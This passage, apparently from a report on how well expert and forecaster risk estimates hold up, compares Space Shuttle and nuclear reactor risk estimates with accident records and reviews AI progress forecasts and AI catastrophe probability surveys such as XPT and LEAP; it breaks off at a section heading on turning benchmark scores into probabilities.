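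Alpert and Raiffa's second group comes closest to testing very small probabilities, and its error rate was 200 times too high. The 500 sets of answers were enough to reveal the error only because it was so large. It would be wrong to multiply an expert's estimate of catastrophe by 200, because the students in that group gave values for unfamiliar quantities, which is a different task from estimating the chance of a single event. People estimating the chance of a single event can also err in either direction. An engineer who trusts a design may put the chance of disaster far too low, while someone who can vividly imagine the disaster may put it too high.

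## Engineering risk estimates compared with what happened

Engineers have been estimating the chance of rocket and reactor accidents since the 1950s, and some of those machines have now run long enough to show how good the estimates were. An estimate can be wrong because the engineers were overconfident and gave too narrow a range, because they overlooked a way for the system to fail, or because their organisation wanted a low figure. These causes have different remedies, so it matters which one led to a bad estimate.

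### An embankment and the speed of light

In the 1970s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) added earth to a test embankment near Boston until the clay beneath it gave way. *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions* (Hynes and Vanmarcke, 1976) reports that seven prominent geotechnical engineers had predicted how much extra height would cause the failure. Each had given a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

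If the experts had been well calibrated and their errors unrelated, all seven would miss only once in 128 such tests. But they were all judging the same clay, so their errors were probably related, which makes this weaker evidence than seven misses on seven embankments. The test is still useful because it isolates one kind of error, the experts' overly narrow ranges. They knew that the embankment would fail and had no obvious reason to prefer one height to another.

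Physicists have made similar mistakes. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), as described in a draft report on scientific uncertainty by the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP, 2008), compared old published values of physical constants with the best modern ones. A single experiment's error bars may miss some sources of error, but the "recommended values" that specialists compile from many experiments are supposed to allow for them. In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,796 ± 4 kilometres per second for the speed of light. In 1941 he changed this to 299,776 ± 4. The modern value is 299,792.458, so his 1929 value was correct to within its stated error, but his 1941 value was off by about four times its stated error.

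The measurements behind the 1941 figure agreed with each other but shared errors that nobody had noticed. A range based only on the errors people have thought of will be too narrow if there are others. Money had little to do with this, although experimenters may look less hard for mistakes once their result matches the accepted one. People who compile constants also face a trade-off, because wider error bars are safer but less informative. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) calls this a dilemma of safety versus precision. After repeated false discoveries, particle physicists eventually began to require results five standard deviations away from what they would expect without new physics. Chance alone should produce such a result about once in 3.5 million tries, so this rule would be needlessly strict if physicists could rely on their stated errors.

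### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, or about one expected loss in 300 years of daily launches. The chance of at least one loss in the first 25 flights was 22% by the engineers' estimate and 1 in 4,000 by the managers'.

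The managers ignored the available statistics in their estimate. Louis Ullian, the range safety official, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket launches, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets and that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets were uncrewed and that, for crewed flights, the "probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

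Feynman also describes how officials came to accept warning signs. The design of the booster rockets did not allow for erosion of their rubber seals, but hot gas had eroded the seals on earlier flights. Because the gas had eaten only a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, officials claimed a "safety factor of three". They also came to accept cracked turbine blades in the main engines. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the certified time. Officials later applied the rule to parts instead of whole engines, then set the limit for the blades at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks.

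The estimates for the main engines varied as widely as those for the whole Shuttle:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure from the main engines |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's estimate was about 30 times lower than the Marshall engineers'. This is consistent with a financial interest biasing judgment, but one comparison isn't enough to establish the cause. The main engines never destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. If the chance of that had been 2 in 100 on every flight, the probability of no such losses would have been only 7%, so the independent engineer may have been too pessimistic. We can't tell from the record which of the other three estimates was most accurate, partly because NASA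 kept improving the engines.

NASA later used everything it had learned to reconstruct the risk at each stage of the programme. In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), the risk falls in steps after major accidents, with no appreciable improvement over the first 25 flights. The reconstruction put the risk at 1 in 12 on the first flight, and collectSPACE reported a figure of 1 in 10 for the 16 flights up to and including Challenger. Even the engineers may therefore have been too optimistic by a factor of ten. Nobody could have learned this from the accident record alone, because a risk of 1 in 10 and a risk of 1 in 100 each give about a 20% probability of exactly one loss in 25 flights. The higher figure depends on NASA's model, which was built by people who knew which parts had failed.

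Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, use this reconstruction to estimate that the real risk just before the Challenger flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time. The estimate is rough because it relies on the lower probabilities that NASA assigned decades later to booster failures and debris strikes. If it is about right, a careful analysis before the accident would have put the risk near 1 in 50. Missed or underestimated failure modes would then explain the gap between 1 in 50 and 1 in 10, but not why management's figure was 2,000 times lower than 1 in 50.

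An early analysis by Weatherwax gave a similar figure, 1 in 35, but another, by Wiggins, gave between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Feynman offers two explanations for management's optimism: officials may have wanted to reassure the government and protect their funding, or they may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. We can't tell from the numbers which explanation is right, but in both cases the problem was organisational rather than mathematical.

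NASA's risk estimates improved after Challenger but were still incomplete. According to the National Academies' *Risk Management Strategy*, a 1995 assessment gave a median risk of 1 in 131 per flight, with 1 in 76 as the 95% value. It left out meteoroids and orbital debris. For a flight about two years later, Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the real risk was three times what a detailed analysis would have shown. Tripling the 1995 median would give about 1 in 44, well above the 95% value. The assessment's range covered only uncertainty about the failures included in the model.

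Changes to the Shuttle also added risk. To comply with a workplace safety directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank. More foam then broke off and struck the Shuttle, which raised the total risk by about 80%. In 2003 a piece of foam punctured Columbia's wing, and the Shuttle broke up on re-entry.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of a meltdown before one had happened in a commercial reactor. In 1957, after polling experts, the US Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of the worst kind of accident at around one in a million per reactor-year. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* notes that the commission also admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

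The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) replaced that poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the work, which took three years, involved 60 people and cost about $4 million. His team drew event trees, which start with a failure such as a burst pipe and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. To estimate how often a safety system would fail, they drew fault trees, which trace the failure back to broken parts and human mistakes. Touzet and colleagues propose adapting both techniques to AI.

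Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and gave accident probabilities an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way. Commercial reactors of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years, with no core melt. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 1,000, there would have been an 82% chance of seeing no melt in that time, so the estimate depended almost entirely on the model. The team also thought it unlikely that they had overlooked an accident that would significantly change the overall risk.

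Three years later, the physicist Harold Lewis and six others reviewed the study for the commission. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), they could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, but were certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They blamed sparse data, questionable statistics and poor treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several systems at once. They also doubted that the risk from fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error was as low as estimated. Other mistakes pushed the estimate up, such as the study team's inability to give operators credit for improvising during an accident.

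Lewis and colleagues called the study "conscientious and honest", so they did not accuse it of choosing a convenient number. They were harsher about how others used and defended it. The summary, the part most policymakers read, did not stress the uncertainty enough. They described some of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff as defensive, at worst with a "siege mentality". In a 1979 announcement, the commission repeated the finding that the study had ignored or evaded some cogent criticisms.

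Defenders of the study replied that its main estimate was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* found that the mean was most likely 12 times too high. If that correction applied to core melts, the rate would be about 1 in 240,000. Although the report defended the study, it supported Lewis on the error bars, which it found were most likely too small by a factor of 13.

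In March 1979, six months after the review, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread what was happening. Rasmussen's team had correctly ranked small leaks and human error among the important risks, and Lewis had complained that the commission was not giving them enough attention. But Benjamin and colleagues say the accident became a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, which the study had not considered. The study was therefore more useful for deciding which risks to work on than for estimating the overall probability.

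### How to count core melts

By 2014, commercial reactors worldwide had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, and Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate estimated in 1975. The count would be higher if it treated the three reactors that melted at Fukushima separately, or if it included the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan, where some fuel melted in 1966, and two reactors in Saint-Laurent, France, where some melted in 1969 and 1980.

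| What is counted | Rate per reactor-year | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima only, as the one accident from a known risk | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |
| Three accidents | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Five reactors, with three at Fukushima | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
| Eight reactors, with the earlier partial melts | 1 in 1,900 | 11 |
| Two accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |

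A factor of five either way gives the study a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. Only the counts in the top two rows fall inside it, so whether the range was too narrow depends on the definition of a core melt.

Benjamin and colleagues use the Fukushima-only count to argue that the study estimated the known risks well. That may be true, but the study was supposed to estimate the total risk, which includes accidents whose causes analysts failed to predict. A count that stops at 4,000 reactor-years has the opposite bias, because it ends shortly after Chernobyl. The study covered only American water-cooled reactors, but that justifies leaving out Chernobyl only if the count also leaves out the years that other types of reactor ran safely.

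Even with an agreed count, there are too few accidents for a precise comparison. Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year, a range that just includes the 1975 estimate.

The dispute over counting began long before Fukushima. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article named after the study's report number, compared the predictions with American commercial experience, world experience, and world experience plus the US Navy's. It defended the study's error bounds, arguing that they were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues had counted about 300 reactor-years for the largest commercial reactors and 2,000 for the Navy's, though they thought the Navy's reactors might not be comparable. With those figures, one core melt would mean a rate of 1 in 300 reactor-years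 without the Navy's reactors and 1 in 2,300 with them.

Analysts have continued to find gaps in the 1975 study. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's NUREG-1150 assessments added pump-seal failures and dependencies between systems, as well as new ways to bring a failing reactor back under control. They also advised caution about any core-damage estimate below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year because of remaining uncertainties. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, argues that risk studies still assume far fewer worker mistakes than operating experience shows.

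### Estimates that held up

Horse-racing bettors, like weather forecasters, judge probabilities well. Lewis and colleagues note that over many races, the final betting odds match the results remarkably well. Both groups get quick and regular feedback.

Feynman's judgment about rockets, which relied on Ullian's launch statistics for other rockets, also held up. He expected that, at best, a carefully built booster would fail less than once in 100 flights, but probably more than once in 1,000. The Shuttle used 270 boosters, and one failed. A single failure can't confirm a rate, but one in 270 falls within his limits.

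One failure can provide feedback if the next project is similar enough. Calle describes two dams built in the Netherlands as part of the Oosterschelde flood defences. The builders planned the first with standard methods and the usual safety criteria, but it became unstable several times during construction. A later probabilistic analysis showed that the overall chance of failure had been high. The builders planned the second dam with the same kind of analysis and completed it successfully.

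Feynman also praised the checking of the Shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each new version as if it were a sceptical customer, and everyone treated the errors it found, only about six in all, as very serious. Programmers therefore regularly learned of their mistakes without endangering a crew. Orr (2015) nevertheless lists software errors that put crews at risk, and cites NASA's later estimate of a 1 in 600 chance that a software error would kill the crew during the first launch. That is about 170 times the risk that managers had claimed for the whole vehicle.

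In *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff argues that we can tell whether experts know how much they know only if they state their confidence explicitly and someone checks it against experience. By that standard, the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was at least useful, because people could compare it with the launch record and see how badly it fit.

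### Which cases get studied

A collection of famous disasters makes experts look worse than they are, because it leaves out the systems that had no accident. Feynman, for example, investigated the Shuttle program because a Shuttle had been destroyed. If engineers correctly give each of 200 systems a 1% chance of a serious accident, about two will have one. Investigators will then find that the engineers had called those accidents unlikely, even though the estimates were right.

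This can't excuse NASA's managers. If their figure had been right, only about one in 4,000 programmes like the Shuttle would lose a vehicle in its first 25 flights. The figure also conflicted with launch statistics from before the accident.

Benjamin and colleagues propose a general rule of adding a margin to the calculated risk for unknown and underestimated risks. The margin depends on how new the technology is and how much pressure its developers are under. For a new technology developed in a hurry, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety, the margin is about four times the calculated risk, so 1 in 10,000 would become 1 in 2,000. Under extreme time pressure, it could become 1 in 1,000. Many AI developers would fit one of these descriptions. But selection matters more for this rule, because it comes mainly from space programmes that had accidents or near misses. Including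 programmes whose estimates had held up might make the margins smaller. The rule also corrects only for what a careful analysis would miss. Even the largest margin would have raised the NASA managers' figure to just 1 in 10,000.

The embankment test largely avoids this selection problem because the experts made their predictions before anyone knew the answer. Such tests are unusual. Van and Barends, in *General Report of Technical Session 3B*, reviewed papers that compared geotechnical calculations with measurements, and found that almost all of the calculations were done after the measurements. The researchers who did these calculations were satisfied with agreement to within 10% to 50%, even though they already knew the answer.

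Investigators also rarely examine systems whose designers were too pessimistic. In *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system*, Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok note that Dutch engineers often suspect that official calculations overestimate the chance that dikes will fail. The engineers may be right, but a dike that holds for 50 years is weak evidence for their view, since it would probably have held whether its yearly chance of failure was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

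## Forecasts of AI progress and AI risk compared with what happened

The engineers at the Boston embankment wrote down their predictions before anyone knew the answer. AI forecasters now do this routinely, and many of the questions they forecast now have known answers, so they make good seed questions. Many of the same people have also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, and their record on these questions might help show how far to trust those estimates.

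### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 experts in fields related to existential risk and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. They gave probabilities for catastrophes this century and for many nearer-term events, then exchanged arguments and revised their answers.

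By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that came true:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
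| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for secondary-school students. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that several AI systems got full marks a year after that gold-level result.

The four results all depended on how fast AI models improved, so together they provide far less evidence than four unrelated results would. Calleo found the same problem with related seed questions. If the four results had been unrelated, they would have been about 65 times more probable under the experts' figures than under the superforecasters'.

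The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology, because they expected faster progress in both fields. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more.

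Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though it did not beat the trend rule. A developer who assumes in a safety argument that capabilities will grow more slowly than the trend should therefore have to explain why.

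### The LEAP panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, the Institute's next project. Since the summer of 2025, the Institute has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of AI.

In late 2025 the panel predicted the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The expert forecast was therefore wrong by about five years. However, according to a reader's comment on that article, the score came from 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than the scores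 suggest.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also asked about the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. This is the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that experts and superforecasters expected by the end of the year had happened in under three weeks.

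Exact wording can decide how a forecast resolves. In the survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

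### Checking Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own from the LEAP panel. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments that those executives predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

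Todd's most striking example comes from mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of them. The LEAP experts had come closer, with a median probability of 60% that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. Todd had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

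Several of his other figures can be compared with the original forecasts or with other people's measurements. One concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, scored it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Another figure concerns FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also covers.

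| Todd's figure | Comparison |
|---|---|
| AI scored 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025 | 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute |
| Most forecasters expected a time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached it in April | Medians of 3 to 3.5 hours; METR published the 3-hour result in May |
| Progress has been 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027* | About 65% in February 2026 and 75% in July, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo |
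| AI scored 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | 40.7%, according to Epoch AI |

The programming test uses a changing set of problems, which may explain the difference in the first row. AI easily beat the experts' forecast under either figure. Todd is therefore right about the direction of the errors in these cases, but he sometimes makes them look larger than they were.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI reports on 421 people who predicted AI's benchmark results for 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, which was almost exactly right. They were also close on a test of machine-learning research, and they slightly overestimated progress on a well-known programming test. These forecasters were unusual, since most had some experience in AI and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

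Even this group made errors that matter for safety. They expected AI to score 62% on a set of cybersecurity challenges, but it scored 82%. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high". OpenAI did raise it. Many had doubted that a model could meaningfully help non-experts create such a threat. They also expected the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, about half the actual figure.

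*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters in an earlier contest underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Correcting every AI forecast upwards by the same amount would therefore be a mistake.

Todd's ranking of the groups may already be out of date. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel now expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. Company executives' relative accuracy about AI progress is also weak evidence that they judge safety well, because an executive who wants to impress investors has a reason to predict both that AI will be powerful and that it will be safe.

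### A trial in which people misjudged the direction

METR ran a randomised trial in 2025 to test whether AI tools made software developers faster. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and specialists in economics and machine learning predicted savings of nearly 40%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

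People had mostly underestimated AI on the benchmarks, but here they overestimated it. A model can do well on self-contained test problems and still slow down an expert who has to explain a large project to it and then check its work. Direct experience did not correct the developers' error, even though they had just done the tasks themselves. AI companies that ask their staff how much AI speeds up their work rely on the same kind of judgment.

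The result was soon out of date. Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports in *Science and speculation* that when her colleagues at METR tried to repeat the experiment with tools from late 2025, some developers dropped out and others changed which tasks they worked on, because they did not want to risk having to do their normal tasks without AI. If the people and tasks that would have benefited most were missing, the remaining data would understate the benefit. METR therefore lost its most reliable measurement while the tools were improving. The developers' reluctance suggests that they found the newer tools useful, but the first trial had shown that developers' impressions could be wrong.

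### A biosecurity forecast with an outdated premise

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters how language models might affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the baseline chance of such an epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming AI had certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

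The experts thought that this capability was years away, but AI models already had it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists in direct comparisons, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. The Forecasting Research Institute says that 27 of the 46 experts who made forecasts had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. However, neither field requires people to keep track of what the newest AI models can do.

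Taken at face value, the experts' own answers imply they should have put the annual risk at 1.5% instead of 0.3%. Over ten years, the chance of such an epidemic would then be 14% instead of 3%. A safety case that used the 0.3% figure would have understated the annual risk by a factor of five, even if the experts' judgments about epidemics were perfect.

But an expert who learned that AI had already passed the test might not move all the way to 1.5%, because they could reasonably decide that the test was a poorer guide to real laboratory work than they had assumed. The Forecasting Research Institute later examined a related question, described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. It told 77 forecasters about a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work, and asked how different results would change their estimates of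 biological risk. Recording their answers before the results came out makes it harder for people to explain away a result they dislike.

Epidemics on this scale are too rare to show soon whether 0.3% or 1.5% was closer to the truth. The estimates may be more useful for comparing safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the experts thought two measures together would bring the risk back close to the baseline. Developers would have to keep their most capable models' weights private and protect the models against attempts to get around their restrictions, and companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA would have to screen customers and orders.

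### Estimates of catastrophe

Forecasts of a global AI catastrophe differ much more than forecasts of test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 6% and 1%.

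The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives newer figures from LEAP and forecasts by language models. It contrasts them with an estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Samotsvety, a small team of successful forecasters, has also estimated the chance of an AI takeover, assuming no other catastrophe comes first.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
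|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| Four language models, 2026 (median) | Similar event | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity | 2.13% by 2100 |
| Samotsvety | Takeover by misaligned AI | 25% by 2100 |
| Amodei | Human extinction | 25% within the next few decades |

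Forecasts disagree partly because their definitions of catastrophe differ. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. This is far higher than LEAP's 0.3%, but a catastrophe in the MIT study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or serious harm to something intangible, such as democratic norms. The MIT figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while LEAP reports medians.

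LEAP's own estimates are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. A safety argument that uses a figure from one of these surveys therefore has to use the survey's definition too.

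The estimates also depend on how fast AI improves:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel has often underestimated AI progress. If it also gives the rapid scenario too little probability, its overall estimates of catastrophe are too low by its own reasoning. The benchmark results are only partial evidence that it does, because the rapid scenario requires much more than high test scores. It includes physical work, about which mathematics and programming benchmarks provide little evidence.

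How people state a probability may matter even more. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages. An Institute employee thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, because the experts already had views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller could still change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

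### Whether accuracy or debate settles the disagreement

The Institute found no sign that the most accurate forecasters in the 2022 tournament agreed about long-run risk. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. Agreement among the most accurate forecasters would have been a reason to give their view extra weight.

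This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because the accuracy scores mixed questions about AI with questions less relevant to AI risk, such as hydrogen prices. A larger set of AI questions might show that people who expect faster progress are both more accurate and more worried. But even a good record of predicting AI capabilities might not make someone's estimate of catastrophe reliable, because the risk also depends on how governments and companies react. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that the technical predictions in an early forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo mostly came true, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not.

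The tournament also tested whether debate would bring participants' views closer together. Participants could earn money for persuading others, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. In the Good Judgment Project, by contrast, discussion made forecasts more accurate. Its forecasters soon learned who had been right, whereas nobody in the tournament could learn whether humanity would survive until 2100.

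The format may have contributed. Participants who commented on the Institute's announcement recalled long written threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one often waited more than a week for a response. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts may also have been unusual, since 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, while only 9% of the superforecasters had. Concern about AI is common in that movement. Live discussion among a more representative group might work better. But the most and least worried participants agreed on many short-run predictions, so evidence from the next few years may do little to settle their disagreement about the rest of the century.

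More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, which should provide some useful evidence. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Whether these probabilities should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but there is no such record for extinction from advanced AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. The forecasts therefore rest on personal judgment, and because nobody can check a person's skill at predicting a unique or extremely rare event, stating that judgment as a number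 makes it look more rigorous than it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that when a government restricts what people may do, it owes them reasons they can examine and dispute, and an expert's unexplained estimate of 5% doesn't provide them. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones.

Cotra is much more worried about AI than they are, but she has considerable sympathy for this argument. She compares science to a court, which excludes some informative evidence because strict rules protect everyone against bias. She expects that if governments relaxed their scientific standards, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI thoughtfully. But she also thinks there is a serious chance that the same caution will get people killed. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon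 dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and she reckons scientists took about eighty years to reach a consensus. AI is changing much too quickly to wait that long, as METR found when its experiment broke down within a year. Cotra hopes researchers can reach agreement sooner by testing AI models and noticing whose predictions come true.

Forecasters Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-run substitutes are hard to find. They suggest also scoring people on how well they predict other participants' answers. In the 2022 tournament, the people who did this best gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This is only slight evidence that the lower estimates are right, because someone can predict their colleagues' opinions well without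 knowing more about AI.

Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, argues more generally in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who make decisions about AI already rely on forecasts, whether or not they state them. A government that leaves AI unregulated is implicitly treating the risk as small enough to accept, and an explicit number at least gives critics something to challenge. Karger does not think forecasts alone should decide such questions.

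This answers the claim that governments can avoid the numbers, but it does not make the numbers reliable. How much their reliability matters depends on the policy. LEAP's estimate of a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 implies about 2.5 million expected deaths, and a tenth of that probability would still imply 250,000. Cheap precautions such as screening DNA orders would make sense under either estimate. A long halt to AI development would be far more expensive, and could be worthwhile under the higher estimate but not the lower one.

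## Expert panels and language models as sources of numbers for AI risk models

The LEAP forecasters estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe as a whole, but a risk model needs a number for each step on the path to harm, such as writing working malware. Benchmarks show which test problems an AI model can solve, but not how much more damage a criminal could do with it. Researchers have tried to estimate these missing numbers using small panels of experts and, more recently, language models that play the role of experts.

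### From benchmark scores to probabilities

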